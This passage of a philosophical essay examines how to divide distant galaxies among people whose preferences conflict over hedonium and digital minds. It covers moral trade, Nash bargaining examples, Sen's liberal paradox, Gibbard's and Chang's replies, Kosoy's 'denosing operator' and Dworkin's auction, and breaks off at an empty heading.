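Supporters of a ban can accept both principles and reply that preventing a being's creation is different from mistreating it. Unlike a slave, a mind that nobody makes has no complaint against anyone. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, quotes the philosopher John Broome's argument that if a woman had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Shulman and Bostrom also think that limits on making new minds can be legitimate. If humans could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, they write, societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by setting quotas or requiring parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs. If that would be acceptable for humans, similar rules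 may be acceptable for digital minds.

The comparison supports limits much better than it supports a ban. Few people would think it fair to forbid a whole group of humans from having children, unless the children were certain to lead miserable lives. By the same standard, it could be fair to cap the number of digital minds or require proof that they would live well, but a permanent ban on happy ones would probably be unfair. A permanent ban might also frustrate people who already exist, since some of them may want to continue their lives as digital minds.

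It is also odd that the living have an exclusive say over the cosmos only because nobody else has arrived yet. If digital minds came into existence, they could soon vastly outnumber humans, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would then give them political control. They suggest adjustments, for example that someone who makes copies of himself might have to share his vote with them. Every generation makes decisions for people it can't consult, so those alive now still have a claim, but it is weaker when they try to bind everyone who comes later. Their successors could reconsider a moratorium or a reserve, but they couldn't reverse a decision to turn every galaxy into hedonium, and they might not be able to undo a system strong enough to enforce a ban on digital minds forever.

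## The case for trade: paying others to use their share differently

Someone who objects to hedonium could pay a hedonist to build something else. If the hedonist accepts, the objector gets a cosmos she likes better, and nobody has to vote or filter preferences first. Supporters of trade conclude that external preferences need no special rule, because the more people care about other people's galaxies, the more they will offer the owners. How much objectors can achieve this way depends largely on what they own when bargaining starts.

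### Trade between people who disagree about morality

People usually trade because they have different tastes or needs. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) introduced the idea that they can also trade because they have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they think matters much more, without having to agree about animals.

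Trade is possible even between people who want opposite things. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. Similarly, people who want digital minds banned and people who want them everywhere could stop spending money to defeat each other and spend it on preventing misery, which both sides want.

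Some evidence suggests that strangers will make such deals. Ord describes websites that matched American voters in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. In 2000, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could agree to vote for Al Gore in return for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. The websites let thousands of people post offers. A federal appeals court later ruled the practice lawful. Another site, Repledge, planned to pair donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could trade. Otherwise, Ord finds strikingly little moral trade and almost no institutions that support it.

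Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, which has two parts. Victoria needs to know that Paul has really given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to help with the first part by making unbreakable contracts and finding good deals at almost no expense. The second part is harder. Paying a hedonist to leave a galaxy alone is worthwhile only if they would otherwise have filled it, and even an honest hedonist may not know what they would have done in a million years' time.

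### Dividing near from far

The largest gains come when each side wants something the other can easily spare. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill list several differences that should persist even in a very advanced society. Some groups will want planets they can live on, or care about the Solar System in particular. Others will want their goods soon, or dislike gambling on galaxies that aliens may already occupy. These differences make two sets of values resource-compatible.

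*Stratified Utopia*, the essay that divides the cosmos into shells around Earth, includes a small calculation of what such a trade is worth. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children and having friends, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total well-being. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side, and y the fraction of distant resources that does. The two sides then score

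U(mundane) = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U(exotic) = x + 100y

The mundane side values the nearby region at 100 and the distant region at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. If they start by splitting both regions equally, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side then takes everything nearby and the exotic side everything distant, each scores 100, a gain of 49.5. Nash bargaining, a standard theory of what two parties would agree on, selects this division because it gives the largest product of the two sides' gains.

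The mundane side's formula includes its wish to own distant resources but no wish about how the exotic side uses them. An external preference can be added by subtracting cy, where c is how much the mundane side would mind if the exotic side used all of distant space. The results are as follows:

| Dislike c | Mundane score at the equal split | Mundane score if the exotic side gets all distant space | Distant space the exotic side gets under Nash bargaining | Mundane score under Nash bargaining |
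|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 40 | 30.5 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 80 | 10.5 | 20 | 81% | 35 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 26 |

The trade still benefits the mundane side even when its dislike of the exotic use is surprisingly strong. At c = 40, the mundane side gains 29.5 points by giving up all of distant space, because the exotic side was already using half of it. Above about c = 49, the mundane side keeps some distant space to stop the exotic side from using it. But people who start from a bad position may still be unhappy after gaining from the trade. At c = 99, the mundane side gains almost 25 points and ends up with 26, compared with the 101 it could have scored if the exotic side had received nothing.

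The starting point matters as much as the strength of the dislike. Suppose the sides begin with equal shares of nearby space, but neither may use distant space until both agree. With c = 99, Nash bargaining then gives the exotic side 25% of distant space instead of 75%. In this example, a right to be consulted, which supporters of a common say want for everyone, gives the mundane side an extra half of distant space.

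Suppose instead that the mundane side has a veto, losing a fixed 80 points if the exotic side uses any distant space. The original trade raises the mundane side's score from −29.5 at the equal split to 20, so both sides gain 49.5 as before. But the veto remains completely unsatisfied, and the mundane side has nothing to offer that would change this. Even if it gave the exotic side everything nearby in exchange for leaving distant space unused, the exotic side would score 1, far below the 50.5 it gets from the equal split. A deal is even harder to reach when two vetoes contradict each other.

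*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such a future at only about 5%. The figure is the product of four guesses:

- a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most;
- a 50% chance that mundane and exotic values have comparable weight when the division takes place;
- a 45% chance that the two sides want different resources;
- a 30% chance that the arrangement lasts.

Multiplying guesses like these gives a very rough answer, and the essay says its estimate could easily change. External preferences mainly affect the third guess. Even if the two sides were certain to want different resources, the product would be only 11%, so most of the doubt comes from the other guesses.

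A commenter on the essay objected that some people's utopias are bad by other people's standards. The commenter thought no compromise was possible between someone who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and someone who thinks life in a world managed entirely by AI would be torture for everyone. The author replied that the claim of compatibility concerns the values people actually hold, and that people horrified by suffering in nature usually care about scale, so distant space would matter to them far more than Earth. The author admitted having no good answer to someone who cared only about whether suffering exists on Earth, but thought such people were rare. Disputes over sacred places seemed more common, such as the one between people who want a Third Temple on the Temple Mount and people who would mourn the mosque that stands there.

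The reply deals with people who have exotic values but care about nearby space. The people in the three recurring examples instead have ordinary wants for themselves and also mind what happens far away. For them, the essay offers only "firewalls", which would stop people in the inner shells from learning about the outer ones. A firewall would spare an objector distress, but it would not satisfy her wish that there be no hedonium.

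Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, reach a similar division of the cosmos through moral argument instead of bargaining. They would preserve Earth and some region around it for humans and other life, and rearrange the rest of the accessible cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary should lie and what counts as value. They hope this arrangement could prevent a war over the future of the cosmos. Earth would also remain if the project beyond the boundary produced nothing of value.

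This proposal gives people with external preferences less than trade might. Baum and Owe consider the view that the entire cosmos should stay roughly as it is, and reject it because a living Earth seems to them much more valuable than a dead planet. Someone who wants distant galaxies left wild therefore has that preference rejected and gets nothing in exchange. Baum and Owe do suggest reserves, or "exopreserves", around places of special significance, such as planets with life of their own. They also describe dividing the cosmos into parts governed by different sets of values. A group could then keep hedonium out of its own part, but would still have to accept it elsewhere.

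### Goods that many people want a little

Trade does less for two groups that both value distant galaxies linearly, even if one use of resources serves both. Forethought points out that if a hedonist and a lover of freedom each own a galaxy and adopt a way of life almost ideal by both standards, each only doubles what they would have had alone. A hundredfold gain would require a way of life that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, and there probably isn't one. This limit may matter more as people get richer, because once they have met their satiable wants, they will spend the rest on wants that never level off.

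Linear values are less of an obstacle when many people share a goal, even if each cares about it very little. In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that all of them value, such as civilisations of happy people. They value their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good and don't care about anyone else's simulations. Without an agreement, they all simulate themselves. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off. Forethought calls such a shared goal a moral public good.

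A second model adds ordinary wants. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, so each has $10,000. A person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what they spend on ordinary comforts, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. Each dollar of simulations is worth five billion times as much to its owner as a dollar of the shared good. If people act separately, each spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on simulations, because beyond $400 another dollar of comfort is worth less than another dollar of simulation. Nobody buys the shared good. If they agree to act together, one person's extra dollar brings ten billion dollars with it and is worth 0.05 to them, twice as much as a dollar of simulation. Each then spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the shared good. Their satisfaction rises from 260 to 505.

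This gives impartialists a reason to welcome some external preferences. In the model, people who care almost entirely about themselves still agree to spend 99% of their wealth on a shared good. If that good is happy civilisations, the result is close to what an impartialist would choose, even under policy A, where humans own everything. If one person with the same preferences owned the whole $100 trillion, they would spend all but $400 on simulations, so in this model the impartialist does better when ownership is spread widely.

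The same arithmetic can work against the impartialist. Forethought acknowledges that people might jointly leave vast stretches of space as nature reserves, which it counts as having no value, or punish wrongdoers excessively, which it counts as bad. In either case, it would rather they had spent the money on themselves. If the shared good in the model is wild galaxies, people leave 99% of the wealth unused, and the simulations, which might at least have been happy, are never run. Someone who wants space wild would call that a great success. Forethought expects such cases to matter less overall because most people's values are not directly opposed, but the wish for a mostly wild cosmos is directly opposed to what the impartialist wants.

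People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group that shares more of their values. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a dollar spent on the nation at 0.01 and a dollar spent on the universal good at 0.0001. If a billion nationalists each give a dollar to the nation, the nationalist values the total at 10 million. If all ten billion people each give a dollar to the universal good, the nationalist values that total at only 1 million, and so chooses the nation. By the same reasoning, people who want a recognisably human cosmos might pool their galaxies to create one and contribute nothing to broader goals. Some people may not respond to such calculations at all. Donors today rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that charities achieve more than they thought, and if their descendants behave the same way, cooperation won't change how they spend.

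All these deals face the free-rider problem. In the model, a person who lets everyone else pay for the shared good and spends $9,600 on simulations scores 755 instead of 505. One remedy is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. Forethought considers a contract that needs signatures from 90% of 100 million people, each of whom values the shared good 0.001% as much as their own simulations. It calculates that each signer would get a benefit worth $900 for $1 if the contract succeeded, but that the chance of success is only about 0.001%, because everyone hopes the others will sign without them. Requiring everyone to sign would remove that temptation but let a single refusal ruin the deal. People could even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay.

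People who object to hedonium would have the same trouble raising money to buy out hedonists, since each objector would benefit no matter who paid. Forethought finds no reliable voluntary solution and currently favours a government that taxes people to fund shared goods they vote for. But a tax takes resources from people who don't want the good, and this one relies on the majority vote that trade was supposed to make unnecessary.

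### Paying from a small share

Even perfectly organised objectors may have too little to offer. Under policy C, all living people together own about two million galaxies. Suppose they all give up half their share to reduce the amount of hedonium elsewhere, and hedonists can switch to a substitute that produces 80% as much pleasure. A hedonist who switches one galaxy then loses a fifth of its value, so a million galaxies can compensate for five million switches. Hedonium would still fill more than 99.9% of what the hedonists own. If the objectors instead wanted galaxies without digital minds, they could buy only about one million.

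They would do far better if they bargained before giving the other galaxies away. Suppose everyone starts with an equal share of the whole endowment and 1% of people are impartialists, all of them hedonists. Without a deal, the impartialists can achieve 1% of the most they could hope for. The other 99% can offer nearly all their galaxies in exchange for a ban on hedonium everywhere, including in the galaxies the impartialists already own. Using the same substitute for hedonium, the impartialists would then achieve almost 80%, so they should accept. They would still reject a ban on digital minds, because on Shulman and Bostrom's less extreme figures it would leave them with 1/120 of the possible value even if they got every galaxy, and they already have 1/100.

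People who want conditions on how others use distant space should therefore put them into the original agreement, or they may sell their influence without noticing. Forethought expects people whose wants level off to trade most of their resources to people with linear values, partly because they would accept a smaller, safer holding near Earth in exchange for distant galaxies that might turn out to be occupied. People who sell without conditions end up in much the same position as under policy C, whether resources were first divided equally, auctioned or allocated in some other way.

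Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, gives an extreme case of unequal bargaining power, in which a slug that owns at most one leaf bargains with a republic that spans a galaxy. If an arbitrator scored each side's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1 and then maximised the sum, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production would go towards pleasing the slug, and the republic would never agree to this. Armstrong proposes scaling each side's preferences by what it would gain from controlling the other's decisions. The republic would gain a leaf and the slug would gain a galaxy, so a leaf's worth of satisfaction for the republic counts as much as a galaxy's worth for the slug, and the republic gets its way on almost everything.

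A person with a generous share who bargains with the owners of everything else is in the slug's position. That doesn't matter if she wants only what her own share can provide. But if she also has strong views about how the galaxy is used, having modest wants for herself gives her no extra power over it. The test for whether the compromise strains or breaks scores both sides from 0 to 1, which measures how satisfied each would be but not what the stronger side would accept.

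Armstrong's rule has a flaw of its own. A commenter on the post imagined that Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally, but Bob already has almost all he wants, so he would gain only a tenth as much from controlling Alice's unit as she would from controlling his. The rule multiplies Bob's preferences by ten to make up for this and gives him 1.9 of the two units. Armstrong agreed that this was correct. No impartialist would accept the rule for dividing space, because it could take most of their galaxies and give them to someone who hardly wanted them.

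### Threats and exaggerated objections

If people will pay to prevent something, others have a reason to threaten it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Ord mentions a milder version, in which someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Similarly, an owner with no interest in hedonium could announce plans to fill a galaxy with it in the hope of being paid not to.

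People with veto preferences are the easiest to threaten, because it takes only one star system to violate a veto. A person who puts a weight of 0.4 on having no digital minds anywhere might score 0.94 if everyone complies and 0.54 if anyone does not. To secure full compliance, she would let the value she gets from her own share fall from 0.9 to about 0.23, which would mean giving up nearly everything she owned. The owner of a single star could demand that price. An honest impartialist could also demand it if he were the last of many owners to agree, because her payments to the others would achieve nothing if he refused.

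Carrying out threats could also do great damage. Forethought notes that many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, so using a small fraction of the cosmos to carry out threats could cancel most of the value of the rest. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so may lose resources to people who are more willing. A law against threats would help, but Forethought doubts that all sides would accept and obey one.

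Such a law would also have to distinguish threats from offers. Armstrong suggests that a threat makes things worse than they would have been by default, while an offer makes them better. A hedonist who always meant to build hedonium and will stop for a fee is making an offer, while someone who plans to build it only to collect the fee is making a threat. Their proposals may be identical, so an outsider would have to know what each would have done if nobody had been willing to pay.

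Objectors can also cheat by claiming to mind more than they do. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong 2013) shows that under three bargaining rules, including Nash's, a liar who knows what the other side wants can get any outcome the rule could permit. The liar declares every alternative unacceptable, which leaves the chosen outcome as the only possible deal. *Lying in negotiations* (Armstrong 2014) extends the result to every bargaining rule. If both sides lie this way, they usually reach no deal.

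In the near–far calculation, the mundane side could gain by exaggerating. Suppose its true dislike is 40, but it claims 99 and the exotic side believes it. Nash bargaining then gives the exotic side 75% of distant space instead of all of it. This raises the mundane side's true score from 60 to about 70 but lowers the exotic side's from 100 to 75, so the combined score falls.

A person with satiable wants who already has millions of stars gains very little from a few million more, so she has little reason to invent an objection just to be paid for dropping it. The temptation is stronger for people with unlimited wants, and for people who sincerely object but could live with the outcome.

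Armstrong's possible remedies for lying about preferences include inspecting the other side's code or history to find out what it really values, and keeping one's own preferences secret so that a liar doesn't know which claims would work. Bargaining with many people at once also helps, because a liar is unlikely to exploit them all with one false story. Safer rules, such as letting a lottery pick one side to decide everything, give up most of the gains from trade. It would be easier to learn how much people care about hedonium or digital minds before anyone offers to pay them to change their answer.

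## Filtering preferences before people bargain

Any bargain needs a fallback, the outcome each person gets if the talks fail. If external preferences help set the fallback, a large group can take away part of somebody's private life before the bargaining begins. But if external preferences never count, nobody can justify a deal in which two owners each change their plans to please the other, even when both want it. A middle position ignores external preferences when setting the fallback, but counts them for any change from it that everyone accepts.

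### Sen's paradox with two galaxies

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Sen (1970) showed why some such rule is necessary. He began with the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If someone prefers pink walls to white, society should let them have pink walls even if most people would rather see white ones. A majority "nosey enough" to care whether a person sleeps on their back should have no say in that. Sen then proved that a society can't always respect both unanimous wishes and even very weak rights of this kind.

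His proof also applies to space. Suppose Ann and Ben each own a distant galaxy. Each values settling their own galaxy at 1 point and the other's galaxy staying wild at 3.

| Ann's galaxy | Ben's galaxy | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Settled | 1 | 1 |
| Wild | Settled | 0 | 4 |
| Wild | Wild | 3 | 3 |
| Settled | Wild | 4 | 0 |

Now suppose society has to rank these outcomes while giving each owner the last word on their own galaxy.

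- If Ben's galaxy is settled, only Ann's is in question, and she prefers to settle it. Society must therefore rank "both settled" above "only Ben's settled".
- If Ann's galaxy is wild, only Ben's is in question, and he prefers to settle it. Society must therefore rank "only Ben's settled" above "both wild".
- Ann and Ben both prefer "both wild" to "both settled", so society must rank it higher.

The ranking is circular, so every outcome in it is worse than another. This completes the proof, because the rule has to work for every possible set of preferences and it fails for this one. The argument uses each owner's right only once, so even a right over a single choice causes the problem. If Ann and Ben cared only about their own galaxies, both would settle and nobody would object.

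According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the theorem to people who describe the same events differently. A hedonist who sees a galaxy as bliss and an objector who sees the same galaxy as waste differ in this way. The paradox can still arise, although some had hoped that allowing for such differences would remove it.

Philosophers and economists disagree about which principle should give way. Sen thought that a society should sometimes refuse a change that everyone wants, although he admitted there is something central in the idea that a community cannot reject its members' unanimous preferences. Nozick held rights fixed and allowed collective choice only among the options they leave open. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whose work Chang criticises, would count every preference, including external ones.

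### Rights that people can sign away

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a solution that keeps both principles. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes it as a system that gives each person alienable rights, which the holder can waive. Ann and Ben could sign a contract to leave both galaxies wild, and each would score 3 instead of 1. The political theorist Brian Barry similarly argued that a liberal right protects people against unwanted interference but doesn't stop them from trading the right away.

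Chang sets out and answers several replies by Sen, one of which is about enforcing the contract. In Sen's original example, which is much like that of Mr A and Ms B, a prude agrees to read a shocking book so that his lewd neighbour won't. The neighbour looks forward to the prude's discomfort but can't make sure that he reads it. Chang answers that this makes the contract hard to enforce but doesn't make its result any less desirable. Enforcement is even harder between galaxies, because light from one may take millions of years to reach the other.

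Sen also complained that whenever unanimity and a right conflict, Gibbard always sacrifices the right. Chang replies that the person who loses the right is the one whose external preference outweighs it. Ben gives up settling his galaxy because he cares more about Ann's, and nobody has imposed that choice on him. If Ben refuses to sign because he believes people should mind their own business, then he doesn't prefer the deal, all things considered, and there is no unanimous wish to override.

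Gibbard's solution has a more serious weakness for space, because it takes people's starting rights as given. Most people agree that adults may choose their own books, but they disagree about who owns a distant galaxy and whether its owner may fill it with hedonium. If Ann began with a right to settle her own galaxy and keep Ben's wild, she would start with 4 points and Ben with none. No contract could then make her better off, so she wouldn't sign one.

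Chang fills this gap with a theory of the starting point. He first ranks outcomes by personal preferences alone, and everyone is entitled to the top-ranked outcome. They can exchange it for another outcome if they all prefer that one. Ann and Ben are entitled to settle both galaxies, and they exchange this for leaving both wild. The ranking therefore does not go in a circle: "both wild" comes first, "both settled" second, and the two outcomes where only one galaxy is settled come last.

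Kaplow and Shavell found it odd to switch principles in this way. Suppose a new law benefits everyone, but one person gains only a penny. Under Chang's approach, external preferences count in the law's favour. If that person lost a penny instead, those preferences would not count. Chang replies that the difference between gaining and losing is what matters. The reason for excluding external preferences was that nobody should have to make a sacrifice to satisfy them, and nobody does when a change is unanimous.

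Unanimity among eight billion people is very hard to reach, because a single person who wants the exact opposite of what one other person wants can block every change. Gibbard would require only Ann and Ben to agree, but Chang's basic version gives everyone the same right to the starting point, so a stranger who wants both galaxies settled could stop their deal. Chang says the unanimity requirement can be relaxed.

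### Private utopias as a guaranteed minimum

A theory of the starting point still has to specify what each person gets. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy 2019) proposes that a superintelligent AI build a simulated universe for every person and adjust it to that person's values. One person could be a king and another could face constant danger. The other inhabitants could be characters without experiences. Friends could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, and any of them could leave. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that the energy in our supercluster of galaxies could support trillions of such universes.

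Yampolskiy's scheme is attractive because nobody has to merge conflicting values into one plan. But he admits that it isn't better for people who want others' values served less well. Someone who objects to hedonium is in that position, whatever her motives, because she wants hedonists to get less of what they value. Yampolskiy also expects that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world that runs them.

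In a 2021 online discussion, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that a reasonable compromise would give every person at least a private utopia. Each utopia would be as isolated from the others as its owner wished, and groups could combine theirs. Nobody could simulate another living person without consent. However, owners could create new people of low status to lord it over, which Kosoy admitted could be bad.

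An impartialist would find this minimum disappointing. One critic guessed that, on a logarithmic scale, it lies about midway between a worthless future and the best possible one. If those two futures differed in value by a factor of 10²⁰, the midpoint would be worth one ten-billionth as much as the best. Kosoy, who is not a utilitarian, cared more about finding a compromise that the vast majority of people could accept.

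It was also unclear why bargaining would deliver even this minimum. Kosoy had imagined a negotiation among all living people in which everyone dies if they fail to agree, so each must get something at least as good as death. That isn't much protection for a notorious person whom millions want to hurt. Suppose his score runs from 0 for death to 1 for his private utopia, and a million others would each gain 0.01% if his score fell from 1 to 0. Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of everyone's gains, would leave him with a score of about 0.01.

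The result depends partly on the bargaining rule. Kosoy preferred Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained. With the same figures, the notorious man would keep about 99.99% of his utopia. Kosoy warned that this rule might still fail if people's best available outcomes were enormously unequal.

### The denosing operator

Later in the discussion, Kosoy proposed a more direct remedy, which removes "nosy" preferences before the bargaining begins. Its ingredients are these:

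- xᵢ is everything that person i experiences over their life.
- x₋ᵢ is everything that the other people in the bargain experience.
- y is everything else that anyone's preferences depend on, which none of them can observe directly.
- uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) is the score that person i gives to the whole outcome.

The denosing operator Dᵢ replaces this score with

(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y)

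It scores each outcome as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as person i would like them to be, given xᵢ and y, so others' actual experiences don't affect the filtered score.

People first bargain using the filtered scores, with everyone's death as the fallback. The result becomes the fallback for a final bargain, in which everyone uses their real preferences. Nobody can end up worse off, judged by their real preferences, than the first bargain left them.

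Kosoy worried about a majority that is disgusted by gay sex and wants it to happen nowhere. Suppose Ann disapproves of Ben's marriage to a man. She also dislikes the war games in his private utopia, and he dislikes the hunting games in hers. Let m be the fraction of his life that Ben spends married, b the fraction of his war games that he keeps, and h the fraction of her hunting that Ann keeps. Death scores 0 for both, and otherwise

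u(Ann) = 7 + h − 4m − 3b

u(Ben) = 2 + 8m + b − 3h

The filter removes Ann's interest in m and b and Ben's interest in h, so the filtered scores are 7 + h for Ann and 2 + 8m + b for Ben. These don't conflict, and both people keep everything they want for themselves. Using Nash bargaining throughout, the results are:

| Procedure | Ben's marriage | Games | Ann's real score | Ben's real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
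| One bargain on real preferences | Three-quarters of his life | None | 4 | 8 |
| Filtered bargain (the new fallback) | All his life | All kept | 1 | 8 |
| Final bargain on real preferences | All his life | None | 3 | 10 |

Without the filter, Ann can use the threat of failed talks to take away a quarter of Ben's marriage. With the filter, his marriage is secure before they start bargaining. They still agree to give up their games, because each minds the other's games more than they value their own. Ann scores one point less than she would without the filter, because she can no longer use her power over Ben's private life.

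This scheme and Dworkin's both remove external preferences, but for different reasons. Dworkin thought counting them denied people equal concern. Kosoy wanted a compromise that the vast majority of people could accept and that wouldn't be worth starting a war or an AI race to improve on. The denosing operator also sorts preferences by what they are about, so nobody has to decide whether Ann's disapproval comes from contempt, religion or taste.

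### What the filter leaves in

The operator works well on preferences about other people's private lives, but it filters out few preferences about distant space. Kosoy didn't discuss hedonium, but under these definitions it falls under y, as does a wild galaxy that nobody visits, because no living person will experience either. The experiences of digital minds made later also fall under y, since only people alive when the AI starts take part in the bargain. Even the hardware that runs Ben's own mind would fall under y if it made no difference to what he experienced, so a person who wanted nobody to become a digital mind could keep much of that preference.

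All three recurring examples therefore pass through the filter, and so do an impartialist's plans for the same galaxies. Suppose Ann objects to hedonium, Ben wants it, and hedonists fill a fraction g of a distant galaxy with it. Ann's score is 10 − 8g and Ben's is 2 + 8g. Filtering changes neither formula, so Nash bargaining still sets g at one half and gives each of them 6 points.

Kosoy mentioned a stronger version, "amplified denosing", for people with extreme views. It also lets person i imagine y at its best:

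(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ and y′ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y′)

If only Ann gets this treatment, her filtered score is 10 whatever happens to the galaxy, so hedonists fill all of it. If only Ben does, the galaxy stays free of hedonium. If both do, neither filtered score depends on g, so the filtered bargain has no basis for choosing one value of g over another. The final bargain can't correct an arbitrary choice, because Ann's and Ben's real scores always add up to 12 and one can gain only if the other loses. The critic who wrote out the stronger operator noticed the general problem that if everyone gets it, nobody is left to pick y.

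Someone then has to decide whose wishes about y to ignore. One possible test is whether a person is too willing to let the talks fail, since a single participant who prefers everyone's death to most outcomes could wreck the agreement. The critic pointed out that it might also catch altruists who fear vast amounts of suffering. Kosoy was willing to apply the stronger filter to committed negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and thought there were few of them. Under the same test, a person who opposed digital minds because they might suffer could lose her say if she considered a cosmos full of them worse than extinction, while someone who merely found them distasteful would keep his.

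Kosoy's main reason for confidence was that most people, though they may pretend otherwise, don't care much about what happens far from them, in some sense of "far" that need not mean physical distance. If so, private utopias would give nearly everyone most of what they want, and y would matter little to them. This amounts to claiming that k, the weight the formula gives to wishes about the rest, is small. For anyone whose k is large, the filter protects their own share but doesn't resolve the dispute about the rest.

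### Copies, lies and newcomers

The operator can also fail when a preference concerns a person's own experiences. Suppose Ann wants her experiences to include a perfect simulation of Ben suffering. This is part of x for Ann, so the filter does not remove it, and if she refuses to give it up in the final bargain, Ben cannot prevent it. Treating the copy as if it were Ben himself causes the opposite problem. Someone who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering in full would instead experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

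Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a more rigorous theory would allow a better filter that ignored whether anyone was running another person's mind. Almost any experience would then satisfy Ann's wish, since the filter could interpret it as a simulation of Ben. The critic answered that Ann could specify her wish indirectly by asking for experiences that came with strong evidence that the sufferer was Ben. Kosoy conceded that the theory had bigger problems at that stage.

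Filtering doesn't stop people from exaggerating their objections either, for example by claiming that tolerable outcomes are worse than death. Kosoy suggested giving everyone an AI lawyer that would bargain as well as possible for its client. Nobody would then have a reason to lie to their own lawyer, and better negotiators would have no advantage. Another critic replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie to one another, so there would always be some chance that bargaining failed. A milder penalty for failure would make lying less risky, and so more common.

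Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed some alternatives. These included inspecting people's minds or past behaviour, much as Armstrong suggested, and using lie detectors, although Kosoy wasn't sure that these could detect self-deception.

The remaining dispute is about people who don't exist yet. Kosoy would exclude them because the AI has access only to living people, and only living people have to agree to start it. If the living want their successors treated well, that wish is already among their preferences. The critic who raised the problem of copies imagined that 90% of people want newcomers to join later rounds of bargaining, while 10% insist on keeping their own power in every round. Suppose that in each round, the people willing to share pass all their power to a new group, and a tenth of that group refuses to share. Those who refuse would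 hold more than two-thirds of all power after ten rounds and over 99% after fifty.

Kosoy replied that there would be only one bargain. The original 10% would keep their tenth of the power forever, which seemed acceptable in return for their agreement, and the critic largely dropped the objection. But a single bargain also means that later minds, including digital ones, never get a say. Their interests count only as far as people alive at the start care about them, while a living person's wish that such minds never exist counts in full.

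## Whether Dworkin's argument applies to unowned space and minds not yet made

Dworkin wrote about people who already existed and wanted things that somebody already controlled. Sweatt, for example, applied to a law school run by the state of Texas. But nobody owns the distant galaxies, and the minds that might fill them don't exist yet. Dworkin's argument is also awkward for impartialists, because their preferences are external, like those of the people who object to their plans.

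### Dividing what nobody owns

If Ann wants Ben to take down the paintings in his house, satisfying her preference would clearly interfere with his share. But if she wants no hedonium in a galaxy that nobody has claimed, Ben can't yet reply that the galaxy is his. We need a theory of what he would fairly have owned before we can judge whether her objection takes anything from him.

John Locke held that people may take unowned things if they leave "enough and as good" for others. Under that rule, an impartialist could take 99.99% of the cosmic endowment without wronging anyone whose wants level off. But the remainder would not be enough for somebody who wants as much wilderness as possible, or for a second impartialist. Pomona College's lecture notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) compare Locke with Dworkin. Both start from a world where nobody owns anything, but Dworkin does not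 assume that there will be enough for everyone, so he needs a way to divide what there is.

Dworkin's method, from the second part of *What Is Equality?* (1981), is an auction. In Iorns's summary (*A Feminist Looks At Ronald Dworkin's Theory of Equality*, 1993), survivors of a shipwreck reach an island and want to divide everything on it. Each gets the same large number of clamshells to bid with. The division is equal if it passes the "envy test", which means nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. First Things' *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of Dworkin's later book, adds that the bidding repeats until everyone is satisfied in this sense. What people pay for a thing depends on how much others want it, so those with unusual wants get more for their clamshells. Dworkin also lets bidders insure against bad luck, which in space might include finding that aliens already live in a galaxy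 one has bought.

Dworkin's principle of equality applies within a political community. The New York Review of Books quotes his view that a government must show equal concern for "all those citizens over whom it claims dominion". He thought people owe less to needy strangers. According to *Dignified Morality* (2014), he held that these duties depend on how badly the strangers would suffer without help and how great a burden helping them would be. Anyone who wants all living people to bid for galaxies must therefore add the premise that humanity should act as one community when it divides them. The premise is plausible, since no country has a special claim to a galaxy that nobody has reached, and the Outer Space Treaty bars national claims.

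### An auction of galaxies

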